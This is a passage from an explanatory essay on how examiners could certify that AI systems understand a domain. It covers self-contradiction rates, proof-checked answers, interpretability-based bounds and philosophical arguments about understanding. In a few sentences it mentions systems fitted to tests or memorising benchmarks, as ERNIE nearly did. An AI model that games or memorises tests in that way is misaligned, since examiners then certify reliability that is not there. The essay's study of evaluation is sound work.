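Programs also have limits that an examiner can overlook. When Beger and colleagues tested the models' programs on inputs from another generator, which interprets the rules more broadly, the share of correct programs fell to about 3%. In one puzzle, every example has three rows of three cells, and the position of the one grey cell in each row determines the row's colour. The broader generator makes wider grids, divides each row into three regions, and colours the row according to the region that contains the odd cell. A solver who has seen only the small grids has little reason to guess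 this broader rule. The fall is therefore due more to the programs being written for a narrower range of inputs than to bad programming. An examiner who assumed that the model could handle the wider grids would still have been wrong, however many small grids its program had handled correctly.

### When a model contradicts its own program

Beger and colleagues also compared each model's other answers with the programs it had written, looking only at programs that gave the right output for all the examples in the puzzle. Correct answers agreed with the program 99.1% of the time on the public puzzles, while wrong answers agreed only 21.1% of the time. Beger and colleagues regard the low figure as direct evidence that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly.

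Much of the contrast would appear whether models got half of all questions wrong or one in a million, because a correct program gives correct answers and a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with it. An examiner needs to know how often a model that has written a correct program still answers questions incorrectly. The paper's appendix gives the number of right and wrong answers behind the percentages, which yield the following rates for all five models together.

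| Test | Wrong answers, public puzzles | Contradictions of own program, public puzzles | Wrong answers, new puzzles | Contradictions of own program, new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 7% | 7% | 19% | 21% |
| Generation | 16% | 12% | 40% | 31% |
| Inversion | 10% | 6% | 30% | 30% |

Each classified pair counts separately here. The rates for the new puzzles are rough because only 128 programs qualified, compared with almost 3,000 for the public puzzles.

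An answer can be wrong without contradicting the model's explanation, because a program can pass the few examples in a puzzle and still be wrong about other grids. On the public puzzles, 52% of the wrong inversions agreed with the model's own program. In those cases the model did what its explanation described, but the explanation was wrong.

Inversion is also a less direct test of compliance than classification or generation. Running a program shows whether a pair of grids obeys the rule and produces the output for any chosen input, so it answers both of those kinds of question. It does not show how to get from an output back to an input, just as a multiplication program doesn't show how to factor a number. Leyton-Brown and Shoham would not count inversion questions as covered.

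GPT-5.4 was the most consistent at classification. It contradicted its own program on about 3% of the pairs in the public puzzles, while MiniMax M2.5 did so on about 17%. The mistakes were often understandable, since the faulty pairs that models accepted most often were generally people's failed attempts to solve the puzzle.

The models wrote their programs and answered the other questions in separate conversations, so they could not look back at the programs. They might follow the programs more closely if they could see them. Most also ran at low reasoning effort, and effort clearly matters. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all five tests on 22% of the public puzzles without a thinking budget and 38% with one. Some puzzles also allow more than one reasonable rule, and a model might have followed one in its program and another in its later answers.

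### Are models consistent enough for a certificate?

To judge these rates, suppose that an explanation covers 90% of a domain, that the procedure is correct, and that the system may give ridiculous answers to at most one question in 1,950. It may then give them to at most one covered question in 1,755, or 0.057%, even if it gives none to the other questions. When GPT-5.4 classified pairs, it contradicted its programs about 54 times as often as this limit allows. The lowest misprediction rate in Mayne and colleagues' study, 18%, is about 300 times the limit.

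An answer that contradicts an explanation isn't necessarily ridiculous. Two doctors may disagree about a borderline patient, so a model's answer about one can contradict its explanation without being absurd. An observer can also mispredict an answer because the explanation was incomplete or because the observer misread it. GPT-5.4 would still meet the limit if no more than one in 54 of its contradictions were ridiculous. These studies don't show whether that is so, because they scored answers only as right or wrong, or as matching a prediction or not. If every wrong answer counted as ridiculous, none of the models would come close to the limit.

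Checking compliance at this coverage takes about 5,260 covered questions without a ridiculous answer. Mayne and colleagues tested each model on 7,000 pairs, so sample size is not the main obstacle. Their cases came from seven fixed datasets rather than from one domain with a stated question distribution. A similar study could be large enough if it drew its questions from such a distribution and graded each departure by how bad the answer was.

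The same rates affect the average score much less. If a system departs from a correct procedure on 7% of covered questions, and the procedure covers 90% of the domain, its average is at least 0.83, well above a passing grade of 0.7, even if every departure and every answer outside the covered part scores 0. If it departs on 30% of covered questions, the highest rate of misprediction that Mayne and colleagues found, the guaranteed average falls to 0.63, and the system would need some credit from the remaining questions to pass.

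## Which explanations can be relied on without asking more questions?

An explanation can save questions on the ridiculousness limit only if the examiner has a reason, other than a sample, to expect compliance. The simplest way to get one is to have a program answer the covered questions instead of the model.

### Running the procedure

Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest prompting a language model to write code that answers the question, which is called chain-of-code. If a computer runs the program and returns its output as the answer, nobody has to assume that the model used the procedure it gave. GPT-5.4's programs for visual puzzles were more dependable than the answers it gave directly. But the examiner still has to find out whether the program is right, where it applies, and whether the system runs it.

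Suppose a system answers arithmetic questions about whole numbers up to a million, of which 60% are bare expressions such as 48 × 50 and 40% are word problems. Its calculator uses the standard 64-bit floating-point format, which stores every whole number up to 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵) exactly. The largest product in the domain is 10¹², so the examiner can know that every multiplication comes out right without asking any questions. The argument fails if the domain is extended to nine-digit numbers, because the calculator gives the square of 999,999,999 as 999,999,998,000,000,000, when the last digit should be 1. Even in the original domain, about one bare expression in four million divides by zero, which the calculator may handle badly, but that is far too rare to affect the limit of one in 1,950.

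The model may also fail to use the calculator. If it skips the calculator on 2% of bare expressions and gives a ridiculous answer to 5% of those, the overall rate of ridiculous answers is

0.6 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0006,

or one in 1,667. The system exceeds the limit although the calculator never made a mistake.

A fixed rule can prevent this by sending every question that consists of two numbers and an operator to the calculator before it reaches the model. Compliance on those questions depends on a few lines of code that anyone can check. Only the word problems still need testing, which reduces the zero-failure test from 5,841 questions across the whole domain to 2,336 word problems. At $10 an answer, the cost falls from about $58,000 to about $23,000.

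If the developer lets the model decide when to call the calculator, the examiner also has to check 3,504 bare expressions and find no missing or mistyped calls. A computer can do this from the record of calls.

The calculator does little for the word problems themselves. For example, the version of Claude that rounded 737 buses up to 738 had divided correctly. Chain-of-code prompting is also difficult to certify because the model writes a new program for each question, and an examiner who has approved one program knows nothing about the next. He can ask fewer questions only if the system stores the approved program and reuses it.

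### Answers that come with a proof

For some kinds of questions, no known program answers every one, but a program can check any proposed answer. The system can then use any method, as long as it supplies a proof with each answer.

A formal proof is a series of statements in an exact notation, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Proof assistants such as Lean and Coq contain a program that checks every step and rejects any that doesn't follow, whether a mathematician or an unreliable language model wrote the proof. A system may fail to find a proof, but it can't get a false theorem accepted unless the checker has a bug or the axioms contradict each other. The checker works only on the formal statement, so somebody still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the original question.

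Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, treat such systems as special cases of a more general arrangement. A model, the prover, gives an answer and then tries to convince an efficient program, the verifier, that the answer is correct. The verifier may ask the model further questions before it accepts or rejects. Write F*(x) for the correct answer to question x. The verifier has to meet two conditions:

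- completeness: there is an honest prover that, for every x, gets the verifier to accept F*(x) with probability 1;
- soundness: for every x, every answer other than F*(x), and every prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most s.

The number s is the soundness error. People write the verifier and prove that it meets both conditions, and the proof doesn't depend on the model. Soundness has to hold even against a prover with unlimited computing power and a full description of the verifier.

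A model's verifiability, β, is the probability that it answers a randomly drawn question and convinces the verifier. Since the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, the model must be correct at least β − s of the time. Verifiability is an average, like a test score, but soundness, the bound s on accepting a wrong answer, holds for every question. Soundness therefore protects users who ask unusual questions, even those who are deliberately looking for failures.

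For example, suppose a verifier has a soundness error of one half. If it repeats the procedure 11 times with fresh random choices and accepts only if every run succeeds, the error falls to 1/2¹¹, or one in 2,048. That is below the limit of one in 1,950 for every question in the domain, without the examiner having tested any of them. The examiner must still restrict how often the model may try again after a rejection, because ten attempts can make a wrong acceptance up to ten times as likely.

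Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. Their model had 6.3 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it worked with pairs of whole numbers up to 10,000. Its proof consisted of two further whole numbers, called Bézout coefficients. For 1,071 and 462, the answer is 21 and the coefficients are −3 and 7, because

−3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21.

Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides the left side, and therefore 21. Since 21 divides both, it is their greatest common divisor. No wrong answer can pass this check, so s is zero.

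The next table shows how often the model was correct, and how often it also proved its answer, after different kinds of training.

| Training material | Correct | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers with proofs, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model learned to give correct answers much more easily than to prove them. After training on plain proofs, more than a third of its answers were correct but lacked a valid proof. Showing it steps from Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the coefficients, removed most of the gap.

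A developer can stop this model from ever giving a wrong answer by replacing every unproved answer with "I don't know". The best version would then answer 96% of the questions, and with 1,000 test pairs the Chernoff bound puts its true rate above about 94%. The verifier marks the answers, so the test needs no human judges. Whether the system deserves a certificate depends on how the examiner scores "I don't know". If it earns any credit, the system gives no ridiculous answers. If it scores 0, as it might for such an easy question, 4% of the system's answers are ridiculous, about 78 times the limit.

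A developer who only wanted greatest common divisors would do better to run Euclid's algorithm. Proofs are more useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as the prime factors of a large number, which anyone can check by multiplying them together. In principle, the method applies much more widely. Amit and colleagues cite a theorem that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though the prover may need an impractical amount of computation. Their training methods also require a separate model for each kind of problem.

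When nobody can write a verifier, a developer might train one from examples of correct reasoning. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives a method that never accepts faulty reasoning. The method starts with a finite set of candidate verifiers, one of which must be right, discards those that reject any of the correct examples, and accepts new reasoning only if every remaining candidate does. The number of examples its guarantee requires grows in proportion to the number of candidates, so a million candidates would require at least on the order of a million examples. The bounds for ordinary learning grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is about 14 for a million.

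A person could also act as the verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier that performs every check exactly, but a human reviewer can make mistakes. If a reviewer accepts one flawed argument in 100, the guarantee for each question is about 20 times weaker than the ridiculousness limit. Asking the same person to check again may not help much, because they may miss the same flaw.

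### Checking a trained model with help from its developer

A developer knows more about a model than the examiner, and might use that knowledge to convince him that the whole model is good. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff formalized this problem in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021). *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) describes their setting as one where a verifier has to check an untrusted learner's result without collecting the data and training the model again, which would cost too much.

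In agnostic learning, the learner chooses a rule from a permitted class that may not contain a perfect one. The learner succeeds if its rule's error rate is within ε of the lowest in the class. The verifier can estimate the rule's own error rate from a modest random sample. It is harder to confirm that no other rule does much better, because that is a claim about the whole class. The prover can help with this by supplying evidence, which the verifier checks against a few examples of his own.

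How many examples this saves depends on the class. Goldwasser and colleagues found one class for which verification needs far fewer examples than learning. For another, the prover has to choose questions and ask for their answers, but the verifier needs only random examples. They also found a class for which verification takes nearly as many examples as learning. Mutreja and Shafer proved a general limit on the saving in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (2023). Learning takes a number of examples proportional to the class's VC dimension d, a standard measure of its complexity, and verification takes at least a number proportional to √d.

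An examiner enforcing the ridiculousness limit gains nothing from this help, because he needs to know the system's actual failure rate rather than how it compares with the best alternative. If he knows the correct answers only for his random examples, a developer whose system is just over the limit can send him the same messages that the developer of a perfect system would send. He can tell the two systems apart only if one of his examples exposes a failure, so he still needs the 5,841 examples of the zero-failure test. Proofs of individual answers avoid this minimum because the verifier can check an answer without being told the correct one.

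### Proofs from the network's own mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a neural network has learned by studying its internal numbers. Such an explanation describes what the system does rather than what it reports doing, and it can be the basis for a proof that covers all of the system's answers.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each had one layer and about 8,300 parameters, a figure calculated here from the stated dimensions. The task was to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A computer can try all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs. Four numbers was the longest list for which Gross and colleagues could do this.

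Gross and colleagues found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the numbers they attend to. When a number rises by one, the attention it receives grows by a factor of about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates. They used this explanation to shorten the proof. One version checks lists of at most three different numbers and uses the network's structure to extend the result to the rest. Shorter versions replace more of the checking with reasoning from the mechanism. Where the explanation doesn't cover part of the network's behaviour, they assume the worst case for that part.

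| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Lists of at most three different numbers | about 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Fuller use of the mechanism | about 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is 16 times shorter than the second, but its guarantee barely reaches a passing grade of 0.7. Of the 102 proof methods that Gross and colleagues tried, those based on a more faithful account of the network gave better guarantees for their length.

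Under the method described in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a false explanation can't produce a false certificate. The method is a program that takes the network and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. If the explanation is wrong, the bound is low but still holds. The bound has no failure probability, because the proof covers the whole question distribution, not just a sample.

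The guarantees are too weak for the ridiculousness limit. A proven accuracy of 95.3% allows an error rate of 4.7%, about 90 times the limit if every wrong answer counts as ridiculous. Trying every input shows that the true error rate averages 0.08%, or one in 1,250, so a typical network in this study would fail even with a perfect proof. The bounds would be weaker still for larger networks. Gross and colleagues identify small, patternless errors as the main obstacle, because a proof has to assume that errors in different parts of the network combine in the worst possible way, even when they mostly cancel in practice. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), which trains small verifiers to question larger models, notes that the method does not yet scale to the problems and models in its own experiments.

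### Estimates that compete with sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on preventing catastrophic behaviour by AI systems, accepts an estimate instead of a proof. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how knowing a system's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure. Suppose a failure occurs only when three independent conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. The failure then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate this, but about three million are enough to estimate the three conditions separately. The smaller number is enough only because the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the failure would be a trillion times more common than the estimate.

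ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that every neural network has a short explanation that a "mechanistic" method can use to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the idea is that the method may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones, as every confidence bound for a random sample does. Suppose a network returns 1 on a hundred random inputs out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Random sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic method that had only a rough argument for an average of 0 would estimate 100/2ⁿ, and would estimate 1 only once it had an explanation of why the network always returns 1.

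*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) carries out this programme for one kind of network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). An MLP passes its input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies it by a table of weights and then applies a simple function to every number in the result. Wu and colleagues gave the networks random weights and random inputs from a bell curve, and estimated the average output without running any input through the network. Their method starts with the mean and correlations of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. For greater accuracy, it also tracks relations among three or more numbers at a time.

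For a network of width n (n numbers in each layer), sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of about ε. Wu and colleagues prove that their method takes time proportional to n/ε² if ε is small enough and the functions between the layers are polynomials. They tested networks up to 256 wide. With four hidden layers, such a network has about 330,000 weights, and the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as sampling to reach the same accuracy.

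The advantage was even greater for rare events. With the computation needed for N samples, the method sometimes came within 30% of the true probability of an event 100 times rarer than one in N. An examiner with enough computation for 10,000 runs could get a fair estimate of the probability of a one-in-a-million failure, which would almost certainly not appear in 10,000 random runs.

This is still far from a certificate. The accuracy is proven only on average over randomly chosen networks, so a particular network can be an exception. An estimate also provides no upper limit that holds with a stated confidence. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had optimized them for the hardware. More importantly, the method relies on the weights being random. Training creates relations among the numbers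 in a network that the method would miss, and ARC hopes to record these relations as training produces them. In a 2026 overview, one of its researchers writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this step.

The explanation ARC has in mind could be as large and unreadable as the network. ARC's estimator would also use the explanation without checking that it is true, so a false one could make the estimate wrong, whereas in Gross and colleagues' method a false one only weakens the bound. An examiner would therefore have to trust whoever monitored the training.

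### Which questions these methods can cover

Running a program covers questions that one approved procedure can answer, such as arithmetic, unit conversions and lookups. Checkable proofs extend this to questions whose answers can be tested exactly, including formal mathematics, factoring and many puzzles. But a lookup returns whatever the database contains, and no proof can show that Acme's list of employees is up to date.

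An account of a network's internals can cover a domain only if both the question distribution and the scoring rule are defined mathematically. Wu and colleagues suggest board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as suitable domains. ARC's overview allows for learning the distribution of real inputs from data, because facts such as how often people ask for help with homework can't be deduced, but ARC has spent little time on this problem. Interactive verification of a trained model needs random examples with correct answers instead of these definitions, but it doesn't reduce the number of examples needed to enforce the ridiculousness limit.

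None of these methods covers questions whose answers only a person can judge, such as whether a summary is fair or an interpretation of a novel makes sense. Many practical questions depend partly on such judgment. For example, a program can calculate a dose from a patient's weight, but a doctor has to judge whether the drug suits the patient. To learn how often the system gets that judgment wrong, the examiner has to ask it such questions.

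## Is passing such a test the same as understanding?

Leyton-Brown and Shoham offer their two-part criterion as a definition of understanding, not just a standard of competence. Many philosophers disagree, and some of their objections also affect what answers an examiner should expect to unasked questions.

### Understanding as reliable answers

Leyton-Brown and Shoham rely on a maxim of the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1878 that our conception of a thing's practical effects is our whole conception of the thing. Two concepts with the same practical consequences are therefore the same concept. On this view, someone who already knows that a system answers reliably would learn nothing more about its understanding by examining its inner workings.

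Alan Turing treated thinking in a similar way in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he considered the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless" to discuss and asked instead whether a machine could do well in an imitation game. In this game, now known as the Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

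The best argument for this view is that we judge people the same way. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, imagines an hour's conversation in perfect Italian with a man named Pietro, after which a friend claims that Pietro is only faking his fluency. The claim is silly, because being fluent just means being able to speak like that. A cold is different, because a boy who wants to stay home from school can cough without having one. Pragmatists think understanding is like fluency, while their opponents think it is like a cold, with a hidden cause that the symptoms only suggest.

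van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, defend a milder pragmatism. We say that other people understand things because this lets us predict what they will do without knowing how their brains work, and we could reasonably say the same of a language model if it helped us predict the model's behaviour.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition has the odd consequence that understanding depends on the question distribution. A system that gets the whole multiplication table wrong could count as understanding multiplication if all numbers up to a million are equally likely, but not if the examiner gives small numbers more weight. That makes sense for a certificate, which should depend on what users will ask, but few people use the word "understand" that way.

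### What right answers might leave out

Potts and colleagues (2021), whose work Leyton-Brown and Shoham discuss, distinguish pragmatism from two other positions. Internalists look inside the system for whatever they think understanding requires, and referentialists ask whether its words are connected to things in the world. Potts and colleagues prefer both to pragmatism because tests are fallible and developers can manipulate them or fit a system to them. Leyton-Brown and Shoham agree that existing tests are poor, but find the alternatives too vague to apply. They ask, for instance, whether linking words to any database of facts would be enough to give the words meaning.

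*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) states the referentialist worry more exactly by asking whether a language model's outputs have meaning of their own or only the meaning that readers project onto them. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues for the sceptical answer, yet accepts that people can use these outputs to acquire true beliefs and even knowledge. A sceptic of this kind can accept a certificate without reservation, because he expects the same answers from the model as the pragmatist does and objects only to calling them meaningful.

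John Searle's Chinese Room (1980) is the best-known argument that giving right answers is not enough for understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room, receives messages in Chinese, and follows a book of instructions to write suitable replies. To people outside, he seems to understand Chinese, but he understands none of the messages. Since he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding either.

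One objection to Searle is that the man is only part of the system, and the room as a whole might understand Chinese even though he does not. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) allows for such cases, in which understanding belongs to a combination of people, models and tools but to none of them separately. The story stipulates that the room's replies are good, whichever side is right. Someone who accepts Searle's conclusion therefore has no reason to expect a bad reply to the next message, and no test score could count for or against that conclusion.

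### A table of all the answers

Ned Block's objection, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), is more relevant to testing. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a judge could say at any point in a conversation of up to an hour. The replies might be those his fictional Aunt Bertha would have given. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would pass any Turing test of up to an hour, but the intelligence in its replies would be Aunt Bertha's, not the machine's.

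Shieber replies that no such table could exist. He compares the Turing test to an interactive proof, with the judge as the verifier. If a machine could handle only half of all possible conversations, the probability that it would respond sensibly to more than 75% of k randomly chosen ones would be below e^(−k/16), which is about one in 500 for 100 conversations. For 300, Shieber gives one in 10¹⁰, but his formula gives about one in 140 million. The Chernoff bound that Leyton-Brown and Shoham use gives about one in 10¹⁷, so his conclusion that the error is negligible still holds.

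A lookup table for only the questions on the test needs one entry per question. A table that covers half of all possible questions is much larger, because the number of possible questions grows exponentially with their length. Shieber estimates that English carries about one bit of information per character, or five bits per word, so there are about 2^(5w) plausible questions of w words. Each extra word multiplies that number by 32. The next table shows the calculated space needed to store one bit per reply, at a density of 10¹² bits per cubic centimetre.

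| Length of question | Possible questions | Space needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about a litre |
| 20 words | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 1,270 cubic kilometres |
| 40 words | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | about 10¹⁵ times the volume of the Sun |
| 80 words | 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ | far more than the visible universe |

Covering only half the questions hardly helps, since it saves one bit, or a fifth of a word.

Denser storage doesn't help much either. Shieber supposes that the machine could store one bit in each of the smallest volumes quantum theory allows, using all of the universe that can affect it. This gives about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. A table of that size could cover only about 134 words, or 40 seconds of speech. Even if the estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit would be only about 800 words, or four minutes.

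A store the size of the universe would also be useless in conversation, because signals would take billions of years to cross it. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber therefore requires a signal to reach the far side of the store and return before the conversation ends. This lowers the limit to about 27 seconds, or to 5.6 seconds for a store with a radius of one mile and the density in the table above. Shieber's blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) puts the limit at "a few seconds", which fits the more realistic one-mile store but not the physical maximum.

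### What Shieber's reply assumes

Shieber admits that Block's machine is logically possible, and claims only that no real machine could work that way. That is enough for an examiner, but not enough to defend Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition, which implies that a table with a good answer to every question would understand the subject if it existed. Someone who finds this absurd can accept Shieber's argument and still reject the definition.

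The reply also holds only if the domain is too large to store. A complete table of answers to the 4 × 10¹² questions in the arithmetic domain, at five bytes each, would take about 20 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. A system that used this table would deserve its certificate, and only questions outside the domain, about numbers above a million, could distinguish it from a calculator.

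The questions also cannot be too repetitive. If 70% of users' questions came from a list of a million common ones, a table with perfect answers to those would reach a passing grade of 0.7. It could stay within the ridiculousness limit by answering "I don't know" to everything else, if that answer scored above 0.

The machine must not know the questions in advance, because it could then pass by storing only the test. ERNIE, which reproduced nearly all of one programming benchmark, came close to doing this. Shieber adds that a transcript convinces only the person who asked the questions, since other readers can't know whether the questioner chose them fairly or rehearsed them with the developer.

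The machine must also work alone. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other. Block describes a chess player who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. If a system can pass questions to a person or another model, its answers may show how well that person or model understands the subject.

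Language models already satisfy Shieber's condition on size. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, about a seventieth of the number of ten-word questions. If it answers most random questions of that length sensibly, it can't be looking up whole questions in a table. But it could still be combining memorized fragments with unreliable shortcuts, because the argument rules out only pure memorization. Shieber says he has answered Block's objection but hasn't proved that the Turing test is sufficient for intelligence.

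### Explanation as part of understanding

Many philosophers think that understanding something means seeing how its parts depend on one another. Chen, Grimm and colleagues report that James Woodward takes this to mean being able to answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" They give the example of two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of measurements. EQUATION calculates the distance as ½gt², where g is the strength of gravity and t is the time. On one imagined test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance.

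With a passing grade of 0.8, an examiner would certify LOOK-UP and fail EQUATION. But if he asked how far an object would fall in two seconds on the Moon, EQUATION would need only a new value for g, which would change its answer from about 19.6 metres to about 3.2. LOOK-UP has no entry for the Moon and no way to calculate one. A person who had memorized its table would know how far things fall but not why. Woodward would say that this person lacks understanding because he hasn't grasped how the distance depends on time and gravity, and that dependence is the explanation.

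*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) summarizes other accounts, which stress different abilities. Some require connecting a fact with the reasons for it, and others require bringing many cases under one rule. Leyton-Brown and Shoham find explanations useful because of this same generality, since a rule that covers many cases also answers many unasked questions. But they treat explanation as optional. A system that never explains anything can still meet their definition, though the examiner has to ask it more questions. On the explanatory accounts, a system that cannot say or show what its answers depend on has not fully understood, however long the test is.

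Leyton-Brown and Shoham could narrow the gap by adding "why" and "what if" questions to the domain. They already cite writers on education who contrast understanding with giving the right answer when prompted, and they see their framework as a formal version of such ideas. "Why" questions alone would not be enough, because a system can recite an explanation that it can't use, as the models with potemkin understanding did. New "what if" questions are harder to answer by recitation. (Unlike the counterfactual questions described earlier, these are scored against the right answer, not against the system's own explanation.)

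### Evidence from inside the system

Internalism was easier to dismiss as vague before researchers could identify mechanisms in language models. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use this research to distinguish three kinds of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it represents different descriptions of one thing in the same way. It understands the state of the world if it connects such representations into facts and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding if it finds a compact rule behind many facts.

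Their main example of a concept comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, with the strongest responses occurring only when the bridge was present. To test whether the model used this pattern, they set the pattern's activity to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then answered that it was the bridge.

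The best evidence for principled understanding is grokking. A network first memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Much later, it suddenly begins to answer new ones well, in effect replacing a table of memorized answers with a rule, and its internal complexity usually falls. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that language models are not simply versions of Block's machine, although memorization and crude shortcuts remain alongside the better mechanisms.

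In their 2026 paper, Queloz and Beckmann argue that this mixture makes it unsafe to infer other abilities from a good explanation. We expect a person who explains something well to predict and diagnose it well too, because the same understanding usually supports all three abilities. A language model's answer comes from many mechanisms working in parallel, some sound and some not, and the ones that produce a good explanation may not produce the next answer. This could be why models contradicted programs they had written correctly, and it is a reason to doubt Leyton-Brown and Shoham's assumption that a system will apply the procedure it gives. A model can also have a sound mechanism and still answer wrongly because other mechanisms outweigh it.

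Queloz and Beckmann would credit a model with understanding when it has sound mechanisms, it uses them reliably where they apply, and they control its output. Reliability is the difficult condition to certify. An examiner who finds a sound mechanism still doesn't know how often it fails to control the output, so the examiner has to sample unless someone can prove a bound on that failure rate.

### Coherence across related questions

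Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proposes a criterion that requires neither an answer key nor a look inside the system. It measures whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent, using a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes a profit whatever the facts are. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation. A bettor sells the model half a share in each at those prices, where a full share pays 1 if its statement is true. The bettor collects 0.65 and pays out 0.5 in either case, for a sure gain of 0.15. By this criterion, a model understands a set of terms to a given degree if no bettor limited to small groups of related claims can guarantee more than a certain profit.

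In tests on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, the guaranteed profit reached 0.15. The worst cases came from negations and from asking the same thing in different formats. Dragonevskiy attributes part of the problem to training on text by authors who disagree, because a model that learns to match each author's style also learns to change its opinion with the style of the question.

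As he acknowledges, a model can be coherent without being competent, because a model that is certain of a falsehood and rejects its negation is perfectly coherent. When he trained models to avoid losing bets, half of the runs in one experiment ended in uninformative answers until he also rewarded accuracy. In the largest model, incoherence nearly disappeared, but the model became almost certain of most of its answers, so some of the improvement was only misplaced confidence.

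An examiner can still use incoherence to fail a system without an answer key. Suppose the system is asked a set of yes-or-no questions, each paired with its negation. If it contradicts itself on 2% of the pairs, at least 1% of its answers are wrong, because each contradictory pair contains a wrong answer. The check can't show that a system should pass, since consistent answers may all be wrong.

### When the disagreement changes a prediction

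Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness. Like the disputes about reference and the Chinese Room, this one is about what should count as understanding, and settling it would not change an examiner's predictions of how the system will answer.

If the next question comes from the certified domain and distribution, the same test results give the same confidence bounds for a lookup table, a calculator or a mind. Evidence about the mechanism could raise the examiner's confidence before the test, and with conservative Bayesian inference he would then need fewer correct answers. But he can't determine from grokking or the Golden Gate Bridge experiment how confident to be in a particular system.

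The disagreement matters more when questions come from outside the tested domain. Someone who thinks the system uses a general rule will expect it to multiply nine-digit numbers or handle falling objects on the Moon, while someone who thinks it has memorized a table will expect it to fail. The certificate supports neither prediction, but the examiner can test both by drawing a new sample from a larger domain that includes such questions.

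Queloz and Beckmann describe a doctor who asks a model about a patient with an unusual case. She can't tell from the model's 95% score on a diagnostic test whether to trust this diagnosis. She wants to know how the model does on similar patients, but which patients count as similar depends on the disease, which is what she is trying to find out. If someone could show that the model reached its diagnosis by following the causes of the symptoms rather than by matching superficial features, she would have a reason to trust it that no sample of other patients could give her.
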